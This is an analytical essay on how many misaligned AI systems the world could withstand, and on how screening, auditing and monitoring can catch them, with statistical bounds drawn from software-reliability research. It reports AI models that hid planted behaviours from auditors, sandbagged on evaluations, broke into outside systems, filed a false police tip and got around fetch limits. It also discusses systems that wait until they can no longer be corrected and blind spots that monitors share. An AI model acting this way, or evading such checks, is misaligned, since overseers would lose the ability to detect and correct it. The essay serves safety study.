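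If humans could copy any strategy an AI used, there would be no critical number of failed systems. Humanity would lose about 1% of its influence if one system in 100 failed, and about 10% if ten did. But some strategies can't be copied. An AI that wins with a surprise first strike leaves nobody to respond. An AI could also threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't make the same threat back, because the AI doesn't need a living body or a working ecosystem.

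Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, argued that an AI that defers to its user will be held back by the user's mistakes, such as failing to see which resources will matter later, while an unaligned AI won't be. Christiano replied that a well-designed AI would gather the resources its user would want on reflection, even if the user couldn't identify them. Wei Dai remained unconvinced that an AI could both defer in this way and compete. Christiano conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

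Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and listed ways it could fail, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction. It is most useful here for checking whether failed systems have any strategy that sound systems can't copy or block. If they do, the critical number could be low even when sound systems control nearly everything. Breaking the law is an obvious candidate, because a failed system can steal money and take over other people's computers, while a sound system has to get permission to use them.

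### Why cybersecurity and biology may differ

The number of failed systems the world can withstand also depends on how capable the systems are overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts in the same proportion. In the two cases they model in detail, ground invasions and software vulnerabilities, these increases first favor the attacker and later the defender.

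For software, suppose that a program has $V$ undiscovered vulnerabilities and that each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. The attacker can use only the ones the defender has missed. With efforts $A$ and $D$, neither greater than $V$, the expected number of these is

$$A \times \frac{V-D}{V}$$

If there are 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. At 90 each, the number is 9 again, and it reaches zero once the defender has found all 100. If the defender finds ten times as many as the attacker, the attacker's expected total peaks at 2.5 and falls to zero when the attacker has found 10 and the defender has found all 100.

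So as AI systems get better at finding vulnerabilities, the critical number for cyberattacks might fall for some years and then rise. The model assumes that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that correlated discoveries would favor the defender, so the similarity of AI models helps here. If a failed system and a sound one tend to notice the same flaws, fewer are left for the failed one to exploit. But the model also assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers or their AI tools add them. They also have to get the fixes installed, which the model leaves out.

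The switch to favoring defense happens only if the defender can cover every possible line of attack. Otherwise, growth favors the attacker indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible in missile defense, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. If a ship fires three interceptors at each missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, 0.8% of missiles get through. On average, that is fewer than one missile in an attack of 100 but about eight in an attack of 1,000, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same.

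They left attacks with pathogens for later work. Biology looks more like missile defense than like software, at least for now. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer within days, but nobody can do that for people or crops. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as Greenblatt thinks, defenders would have to protect most of the world's plants as well. One failed system with access to a laboratory might therefore be enough for a biological attack, even if a cyberattack on the same scale would take many.

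Some writers doubt that such judgments mean much. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no built-in offense-defense balance and that strategy and politics largely determine their effects. It points out that even defensive weapons such as anti-missile systems can be destabilizing, but allows that biotechnology is partly an exception. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance rarely changes, citing the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. Cullen O'Keefe replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. O'Keefe is clearly right, since deaths also depend on how often anyone chooses to attack, and deterrence can keep attacks rare even when they would be easy.

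### Why the critical number is not fixed

So far we have mostly counted all failures equally toward the critical number, but one very capable system could do as much damage as many weaker ones. Suppose ten ordinary failures are enough for catastrophe, but one of the 100 systems is as powerful as ten others. That system's failure alone would then be enough, so the tolerable rate falls from 4.2% to about 1%. With five such systems, it falls to 0.2%. A developer could hold the strongest systems to a stricter limit than the rest.

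A head start has the same effect, because the first system to reach a new level of capability has no equals to restrain it and may stay ahead for months. If ten of the 100 systems have a decisive lead at some point, the world cannot withstand a failure in any of those ten, and the tolerable failure rate for them is about 0.1%. Several people who replied to Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* likewise expected power over AI to be much more concentrated than his argument requires, and thought that developers who took care over alignment would fall behind. Barak answered that customers will want aligned systems because they are more useful. The objection to this was that a system hiding its aims would look just as useful until it acted.

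The 100 systems will also not all exist at once. If developers train them in five generations of 20 and retire each generation when the next arrives, a failed system faces at most 19 others. If defenders need ten times the attackers' capability, the critical number within a generation is two failed systems, and the tolerable failure rate is about 0.3%. That is roughly a thirteenth of the rate for 100 systems in use together, although the total number of systems and the balance between attack and defense are the same.

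The number of failed systems the world can withstand depends partly on whether they cooperate. Failed systems with unrelated goals might get in each other's way, so ten failures could be little worse than one. But they might also all want less human oversight and work together to get it. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face are a bad sign for any plan that relies on the other systems to help the defenders, although separately trained systems may cooperate less readily than copies of one model.

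Nobody knows the critical number of failures, so developers have to allow for several possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it is ten and a 10% chance that it is one. The possibility that it is one accounts for almost all of the risk, and the tolerable failure rate is about 1 in 950, compared with 1 in 24 if they were sure it was ten. If they think one and ten are equally likely, the tolerable rate is about 1 in 4,950, only twice what it would be if they were sure one failure was enough.

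## Allowing for failures that are detected and corrected

A failed system counts toward the critical number only if nobody stops it in time. Developers catch some failures before release, catch some in use, and never catch others. *Detection coverage* is the share of failures that checks catch before they do serious harm. If coverage is $c$, developers can tolerate a failure rate $1/(1-c)$ times as high. In the running example, where one failure is enough for catastrophe, 90% coverage would raise the tolerable rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

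A failure detected before release may already have done harm. The models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests, when some of them had not yet been released. A failure found in testing therefore counts as caught only if the test was safe.

### Screening before release

Suppose that 1% of systems are failures, and that a developer's checks reject 90% of the failures but also 5% of the sound systems. Out of 10,000 systems, the checks reject 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 sound systems. That leaves 9,415 systems, of which 10, or about 0.11%, are failures.

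Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence, puts this in general form. If $f$ is the share of sound systems that the checks wrongly reject, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The checks have made the systems nearly ten times safer, but 0.11% is still more than ten times the limit. If developers release 100 systems that passed, the chance that at least one is a failure is about 10%. Meeting the limit takes coverage of just over 99%:

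| Share of failures caught | Failure rate among systems that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 190 |
| 90% | 1 in 940 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 94,000 |

Most of the rejections in this example are false alarms, since only 90 of the 585 rejected systems are failures. A developer who has spent heavily on a rejected model can therefore truthfully say that it is probably fine. But the chance that it is a failure is about 15%, or roughly 1,500 times the limit.

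### Retraining until a system passes

When a model fails a check, developers will usually train it again rather than abandon it. The effect of retraining depends on why the model failed.

If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of failure, starting again from scratch does no harm. A system that passes on the fourth attempt is as safe as one that passes on the first. But suppose the method is all-or-none, with a 1% chance that every system it produces is a failure. Each rejection is then evidence that the method is bad, and a later pass only partly cancels it:

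| First pass comes on | Chance of failure, independent | Chance of failure, all-or-none |
|---|---|---|
| 1st attempt | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2nd attempt | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| 3rd attempt | 0.11% | 26% |
| 4th attempt | 0.11% | 86% |

Suppose the checks make their mistakes independently on each attempt. If the method is bad, a developer who keeps trying until a system passes will eventually release a failure. The chance of releasing one is then back to 1%, the same as with no checks. After two rejections in a row, there is a 77% chance that the method is bad, so the developer should investigate the method instead of trying a third time.

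Patching the rejected model is cheaper than starting again, but it may only hide the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models hidden behaviors and then trained them not to confess to these under questioning. The models confessed far less often, but all of them still showed the behavior more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites a similar result from Lee and colleagues, who found that after attempts to make models forget things, a few steps of further training brought the unwanted behavior back.

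Patching can undo a good part of the benefit even if it hides only a small share of the flaws. If it fixes 80% of the 90 rejected failures and hides the flaw in the other 18, the developer releases 28 failures in 10,000 systems instead of 10. If it hides half of them, the developer releases 55. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping some checks in reserve and never training a model to pass them. But those checks stay useful only if developers respond to a rejection by changing the training method. If they instead patch models until the reserve checks pass, patching can hide flaws from those checks too.

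### How often auditors find planted flaws

The 90% in these examples is an assumption. Researchers measure real coverage by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is can find it.

AuditBench is the largest of the trials described here. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was a bias toward Russia's interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the versions learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

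The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at some length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write many varied pieces of raw text for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that look at a model's internal workings helped less. One that pushes the model's internal state toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22%, partly because the models then confessed to misbehavior they didn't have.

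The auditor's success rate varied more between targets than between most tools. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a real failure would resemble. Screening would reduce a 1% failure rate to about 1 in 225 with 58% coverage, but only to about 1 in 120 with 22% coverage.

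These rates could understate what a serious audit of a frontier model would catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a developer could combine tools, run many audits and add human experts. But the trial was also easier than a real audit, because the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The researchers note that narrow training of this kind may also leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerges on its own. Every model had a planted behavior, so the trial doesn't show how often the auditor would reject a sound one. Without that rate, a developer can't tell how many sound models it would reject to reach high coverage.

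Human auditors have done better in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model, and three of four teams found it. This is encouraging, but a result from only four teams is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model.

Other trials give less reason for optimism. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The team could not identify them through conversation alone. Some other techniques looked promising, but only after the team had learned which models were underperforming, and the paper says this is not strong evidence that they would have worked beforehand. The study had only ten models and one team, too few to estimate a detection rate.

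*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tests detection in conditions closer to actual use. The organizers chose ten new research questions in AI safety, each small enough to finish within two weeks. A researcher produced both honest and sabotaged runs. Auditors examined the record of a single run without knowing which kind it was, and they struggled to catch the sabotage. Their difficulty matters because developers already use AI for much of their research, possibly including the research behind their safety checks.

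Auditing methods may improve quickly. One newer approach is to briefly train a suspect model to show a bad behavior and measure how fast it learns, since a model that already has the behavior should learn it sooner. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* finds that this works reliably only if the auditor trains the right fraction of the model's parameters. But 90% coverage still looks optimistic for a well-hidden flaw, and none of these trials comes close to showing 99%.

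### How long a failure goes unnoticed in use

Engineers have a simple formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as an emergency valve that has rusted open. It is part of the approach in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Suppose that hidden failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and that someone checks the equipment every $T$ years. A failure can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval before anyone finds it. The average chance that the equipment is in an undiscovered failed state is therefore

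$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

For example, if a valve fails once in ten years on average and engineers test it every year, it has about a 5% chance of not working when they need it. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.4%. The formula assumes that $\lambda T$ is small, that every test finds any failure, and that repairs are immediate.

The definition used here counts a failed AI system as a failure from the day it leaves training, even though its dangerous behavior begins later, in use. If a system has a 1% chance per year of starting to behave dangerously, the formula gives the chance that it is behaving dangerously and undetected at any given moment.

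Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives an idea of how long that can take. It describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on fetching web pages. In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip from an invented witness.

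According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police, who were affected by it, heard about it on October 7, 81 days after it was sent. The police called this two-month delay "unacceptable".

The tip was not a failure in the sense used here, and it did little harm because it went to a spam folder. The delay still shows how long misbehavior can go unnoticed. An average delay of 72 days would be equivalent to checking about every five months. A system with a 1% yearly chance of starting to misbehave would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of misbehaving unnoticed at any given time. With 100 such systems, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one was misbehaving unnoticed. Weekly checks would reduce this to just under 1%.

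In fact, there was no regular interval. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across the false tip while reviewing old test records. Anthropic had begun the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left the tests it considered less risky until last. That order was sensible, but misbehavior in the supposedly safe tests could continue until they were reviewed. Novaknown also cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a government form, 19 of them in August, while the tip was still undiscovered.

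Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the earlier cybersecurity incidents either. These delays happened because nobody had looked, and delays of that kind are the easiest to fix. By the time of the October disclosure, Anthropic had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

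Monitoring AI systems more often produces many more false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that uncovered four cybersecurity incidents. In a search of that size, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would raise about 480 false alarms, which people could check by hand. At one in a thousand, it would raise about 480,000, and people would need other AI models to sort through them.

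### When the interval matters more than the average

The formula for valves doesn't account for the possibility that an AI system's misbehavior can itself be the emergency. A stuck valve is harmless until an emergency requires it, and emergencies occur independently of whether the valve is stuck. When the AI system's misbehavior is the emergency, the check has to come before the damage is irreversible.

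If damage takes $h$ days to become irreversible and checks come every $T$ days, the chance that a check comes in time is $h/T$ when $h$ is less than $T$. With weekly checks, the chance is one in seven if the damage becomes irreversible in one day. The attack on Hugging Face spread among the agents within hours, so even a daily check could have come too late to stop it.

Stopping the fastest attacks requires checking actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behavior it recognizes, the interval between checks is effectively zero. But the false police tip would probably not have triggered it, since that model had permission to use the web and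 only filled in a form.

A problem that a check can't recognize stays undiscovered until the system is retired, however often the check runs. Suppose that each system stays in use for two years, and that weekly checks find 90% of problems the first time they run but never find the other 10%. The average problem then goes unnoticed for about 40 days, compared with three and a half if the checks found everything. Checking every hour would barely reduce the 40-day average, because almost all of it comes from the 10% that the checks never find.

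### When checks share a blind spot

If a developer screens systems before release and monitors them afterwards, and each stage catches 90% of the failures that reach it, only 1% of failures get past both. The 1% failure rate then falls to about 1 in 9,400, which nearly meets the limit. But this requires the two stages to miss different failures. If monitoring misses everything that screening missed, the rate stays at 1 in 940, as with screening alone.

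Eckhardt and Lee's result about separately written programs applies here, with flaws in place of inputs. If some flaws are harder to find than others, two checks will both miss a flaw more often than they would if their misses were independent. AuditBench gives an example of this and also shows how different checks can help. Using ordinary conversation, the auditor found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When the auditor could also read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios, it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs but the habit of agreeing in 41.

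In these figures, a single audit by ordinary conversation misses about 40% across the two behaviors. If misses were independent overall, a second identical audit would leave 16%, but we estimate it would leave about 27%, nearly all from the second behavior. Using Petri for the second audit would leave about 15%. Both estimates treat repeated runs on the same behavior as independent. A different check can therefore catch more than a repeat of the first, even if it is no better on average.

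The tools helped least on the hardest group of models, where they were most needed. None raised the auditor's success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over ordinary conversation, and most lowered it. The problem is worse if the auditor and the monitor are themselves AI models that tend to make the same mistakes, because they may well miss the same flaws.

A shared blind spot can also affect all 100 systems at once. The table compares three cases with the same average failure rate of 1% and the same average coverage of 90%:

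| Failures and checks | At least one undetected failure | Three or more | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, independent misses | 9.5% | 0.015% | practically zero |
| Independent failures, checks that catch all or none | 6.3% | 0.8% | practically zero |
| All systems fail or none, and checks catch all or none | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In every row, the expected number of undetected failures is 0.1. If one undetected failure is enough for catastrophe, shared blind spots slightly lower the risk, for the same reason that correlated failures did. If three are needed, the possibility that the checks don't work at all makes catastrophe about 50 times as likely as independent misses would. In the last row, the chance that all 100 systems are undetected failures is 1 in 1,000, which is too high for any limit much stricter than 1%.

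A flaw that every system shares is also the easiest to find, if the checks can detect it. Each of the 100 systems would have a 90% chance of being rejected, so the developer would see about 90 rejections instead of the usual five false alarms and would know at once that something was wrong with the method. Catching more individual failures therefore adds little protection against a shared flaw. The developer needs at least one check that works on a different principle from the others.

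Organizations can have blind spots too. The Next Web reports that all four cybersecurity incidents Anthropic found came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so several models attacked real systems because of the same mistake. Anthropic has since also searched the records of its recent internal tests and found more configuration errors that models had used, but none that led to an outside system being compromised.

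### Barak's case for detection

Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention. He recalls that Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, used to say burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock.

Barak is thinking mainly of people who misuse AI. Someone determined to build a biological weapon will look for the information elsewhere if a model refuses to help. The answers to many biology questions also have both good and bad uses, so it is often unclear whether a model should refuse. Most importantly, an attacker has to get past refusals only once but has to escape monitoring on every attempt.

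The difference is large. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor notices only 5% of harmful requests, it has the same 99.4% chance of noticing that person at least once. (Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is generous to the attacker in the first case and to the monitor in the second.)

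Barak adds that monitors can be more sensitive than refusals, because a wrong flag only takes someone time to investigate, while a wrong refusal makes the model less useful. He thinks safety may eventually require more computing power for monitoring than for the AI's work. He acknowledges that monitoring everything people do with AI would threaten their privacy, a problem that matters less when a developer is monitoring its own agents.

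If a failed system runs as thousands of instances, developers have many chances to detect the failure, and once they find a dangerous disposition in one instance, they can withdraw all of them. Developers also learn much more about the training method from monitoring than from successfully blocking harmful actions, and they can use that information to make the next system safer.

One objection is that a capable system may wait to act until correction is no longer possible. Barak's attacker has to make many attempts, but a system that behaved well until it could take control might need only one. A monitor that notices 5% of harmful acts would then have a 5% chance of noticing that attempt, perhaps too late. Detection also helps only if someone can respond, and Barak assumes that sound systems will remain strong enough to do so.

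This reply is most convincing for the most capable systems. A weaker system can't put itself beyond correction, and waiting is risky for any system that its developers might soon replace. A system could also misjudge its chances and act too early, which would give its developers the warning they need. But developers can't count on that, and a model that recognizes tests may give no warning during screening either.

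The tolerable failure rate depends heavily on how many failures would wait in this way. Suppose half of them would, and checks catch none of those but 90% of the rest. The checks then catch 45% of all failures, which raises the tolerable rate only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,500. Even if checks caught all the failures that don't wait, the tolerable rate would rise only to 1 in 5,000.

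## Estimating the failure rate from systems already trained

A developer who needs a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 also has to show that their training method achieves it. The most direct evidence is the record of systems the method has already produced.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a developer has trained 20 systems with one method and none has failed. If each system fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^{20}$. The *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence is the highest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5%. Here the bound is about 14%, so having no failures among 20 systems is compatible with any failure rate up to about 14%.

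For $n$ clean systems, setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this approximation the "rule of three". At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The bound falls slowly as more systems are trained without a failure. Even if all 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations had used the same method and none had failed, the method's failure rate could still be almost 9%. At that rate, the next 100 systems would include about nine failures.

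The record also has to be complete. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets out when past use counts as evidence that software is reliable. The software must have been exactly the same version throughout, the conditions must match the intended future use, and someone must have noticed every failure. For AI systems, the last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a failed system that behaves well until it can take control looks like a success in the record. If checks notice only a share $c$ of failures, the bound rises to about $3/(cn)$. With 58% coverage, the best that any tool achieved in AuditBench, finding no failures in 20 systems is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 24%. With the 22% coverage on the hardest group of models, the limit is 63%.

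The record so far may not be clean. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has had failed training runs, and that Anthropic had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of "a rather bad alignment mistake". These may not count as failures here, since a developer who rewinds a run may fix the problem before the system leaves training. But leaving such runs out of the record makes the method look better than it is. One failure among the 20 systems would raise the bound from 14% to 22%.

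### Why checking takes more systems than training

If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the tolerable rate is about $R/N$. By the rule of three, the number of clean systems needed to demonstrate it is

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3N}{R}$$

In the running example, this is 30,000 systems, or 300 times the 100 that the developers want to train. The ratio is $3/R$ however many systems they plan, so a stricter limit raises it. With a limit of one in a million, they would need three million test systems for every one they planned to use. At about 15 near-frontier models a year, training 30,000 would take 2,000 years.

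A method that only just met the limit would also be very likely to fail this test, with an average of three failures in 30,000 systems and a 95% chance of at least one. To have a 90% chance of passing, a method would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. And if one failure is enough for catastrophe, training 30,000 test systems is far more dangerous than training the 100, unless the developer can safely contain every test system.

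A higher critical number makes the test much easier:

| Critical number | Tolerable failure rate | Clean systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,950 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 670 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 230 | 700 |
| 5 | 1 in 77 | 230 |
| 10 | 1 in 24 | 70 |

Developers could realistically train 70 systems, so whether a track record could demonstrate the required failure rate depends on how many failures the world can withstand, which is disputed. But the table assumes that failures are independent. If they are correlated, the track record is weaker evidence and the risk is higher.

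### Correlated systems are a smaller sample

Count each failure as 1 and each sound system as 0, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two systems. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same. If one outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of failures among $n$ systems has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent systems it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The $n$ correlated systems are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

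$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation | 20 systems are worth | 100 systems are worth | 30,000 systems are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the number of systems $n$ is large, the effective sample size cannot exceed about $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between failures. When failures are rare, $\rho$ is almost equal to the shared fraction $\beta$, for which 20% to 50% seemed a reasonable range. At 20%, even an enormous record is equivalent to only five independent systems. An effective sample of 70, which is enough for a critical number of ten, would require a correlation below about 1.4%.

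The formula is exact for the precision of an average but only a rough guide for a record with no failures. For such a record, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which the failure rate itself varies with the circumstances, gives a tighter upper bound on the failure rate. With a correlation of 20%, the bound after 20 systems without a failure is about 36%, compared with 51% using the effective sample size. After 30,000 systems without a failure, it is about 8%, which is still 800 times the required rate.

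Correlation between failures can also make the rate easier to estimate. If a method works for every system or for none, and nothing about it changes, one sound system proves that the next 100 will be sound too. When the shared circumstances change, for instance because developers move to a new base model, fewer past systems are informative, and there may be none from the new circumstances.

### Two classic results from software engineering

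Software engineers reached similar conclusions about programs that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period without failures shows about a program. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor starts with no opinion about the rate. If the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

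$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to test for a billion hours. An assessor can test for less time only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. In one example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe from the start that the program can run for a million.

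They applied the same reasoning to development methods. If all $n$ products of a method have succeeded, and the assessor began by thinking every success rate equally likely, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successes, the next product has a 1 in 22 chance of failing.

We can extend this to many future systems by multiplying the chances for each one in turn. Most of the terms cancel, so the chance that the next $N$ systems all succeed is

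$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

After 20 clean systems, the chance that the next 100 are all sound is 17%. Getting the chance of any failure among the next 100 down to 1% takes about 9,900 clean systems, which is 99 times as many as the developers want to train. The rule of three gives a figure about three times higher, 30,000, because it uses a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate instead of averaging the risk over possible rates.

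The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it treats a 90% failure rate as no less likely than a 1% rate. But Littlewood and Strigini thought the calculation was optimistic overall, because it assumes that the new product is just like the old ones. They also doubted that strong initial confidence in a method was usually justified, since software engineering had a long history of bold claims with little evidence.

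Finding and fixing problems is another way to gain confidence, but it has diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, engineers had found 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time and 130 after 74,364. Total running time had increased nearly 12 times, but the expected time to the next failure had increased less than four times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer and harder to find. Developers who correct an alignment method after each visible problem can probably expect the same diminishing returns.

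Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, were even more pessimistic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also extrapolated from the rate at which engineers had been removing bugs from six real programs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug the engineers needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

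Adding redundant programs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run both for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the programs fail independently. The testers would then calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million, because the tests run far faster than real use. But testing an alignment method once takes a whole training run, so a substitute that needs much less time and compute would be very valuable.

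Both papers prove that testing can't demonstrate very high software reliability in a feasible time, assuming that testers treat the program as a black box and that its failure rate is constant. The papers don't rule out achieving such reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who achieved it would not know until after a great deal of use.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back almost 20 years and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that made doubts about the tests themselves matter more, such as whether they would detect every failure. They objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the dependability anyone could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They were also disappointed that the industry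 had kept so few records of how well its methods worked. AI developers risk repeating this mistake. A public count of training runs for each method, including abandoned runs, would at least give assessors a sample to work with.

### Starting from prior confidence

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a method needs a shorter record. The method in the earlier example has a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes one system in ten fail. If the flaw exists, the chance of 20 systems without a failure is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. By Bayes' rule, such a record reduces the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 1.3%. The chance of any failure in the next 100 systems also falls to about 1.3%, and three more systems without a failure would bring it within the 1% limit.

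This depends on the guess that the flaw affects one system in ten. If it affects one in 100, 20 clean systems are likely even with the flaw, so the probability of the flaw falls only to 8.3%. The chance of a failure in the next 100 systems is then about 5%.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by assuming the worst case consistent with what the assessor is willing to say. Here, that is a flaw affecting about 1.8% of systems, which is common enough to cause a failure in most batches of 100 but rare enough that it usually wouldn't show up in 20. The chance of a failure in the next 100 systems is then at most about 6%, however common the assessor thinks the flaw would be.

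Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out this approach for programs such as reactor shutdown systems. An expert only has to state one belief, namely a confidence of $1-x$ that the probability of failure on each demand is below $y$. With no further evidence, the worst case is that the program fails at rate $y$ if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong, which gives

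$$x + y - xy$$

The doubt $x$ usually accounts for most of the failure rate an expert can claim. To claim a rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert has to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But even a few successes rule out a program that always fails. An expert who is 99% confident of a rate below 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only about 1 in 95, but can claim about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

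The improvement is so large because Bishop and colleagues were asking about the next demand alone. They warn that the worst case is different for a long series of demands. For the running example, what matters is whether any of the next 100 systems fails. Suppose that an assessor believes the per-system failure rate is at most 1 in 20,000, which is half of the tolerable rate. The table shows how confident the assessor must have been before seeing the record, for the total risk to stay within 1% in the worst case:

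| Clean systems in the record | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 30% |

A record of 20 clean systems barely changes the requirement, so nearly all the assurance has to come from the prior belief. Few people who study the problem seem that confident. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher recalls estimates from early 2024 for three ways that training could produce misaligned systems. The estimated chances of each being a catastrophic problem were 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. These aren't estimates of a per-system failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with 99% confidence that the rate is tiny.

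Bishop and colleagues also consider an expert who thinks the program might have no faults. If the program runs long enough without failing, the expert can become almost certain that it has none, even after starting with only a slight belief in this. They expect experts to find the probability of having no faults easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, at least for very simple, formally verified programs. This reasoning is hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody can inspect a training method and conclude that it always works.

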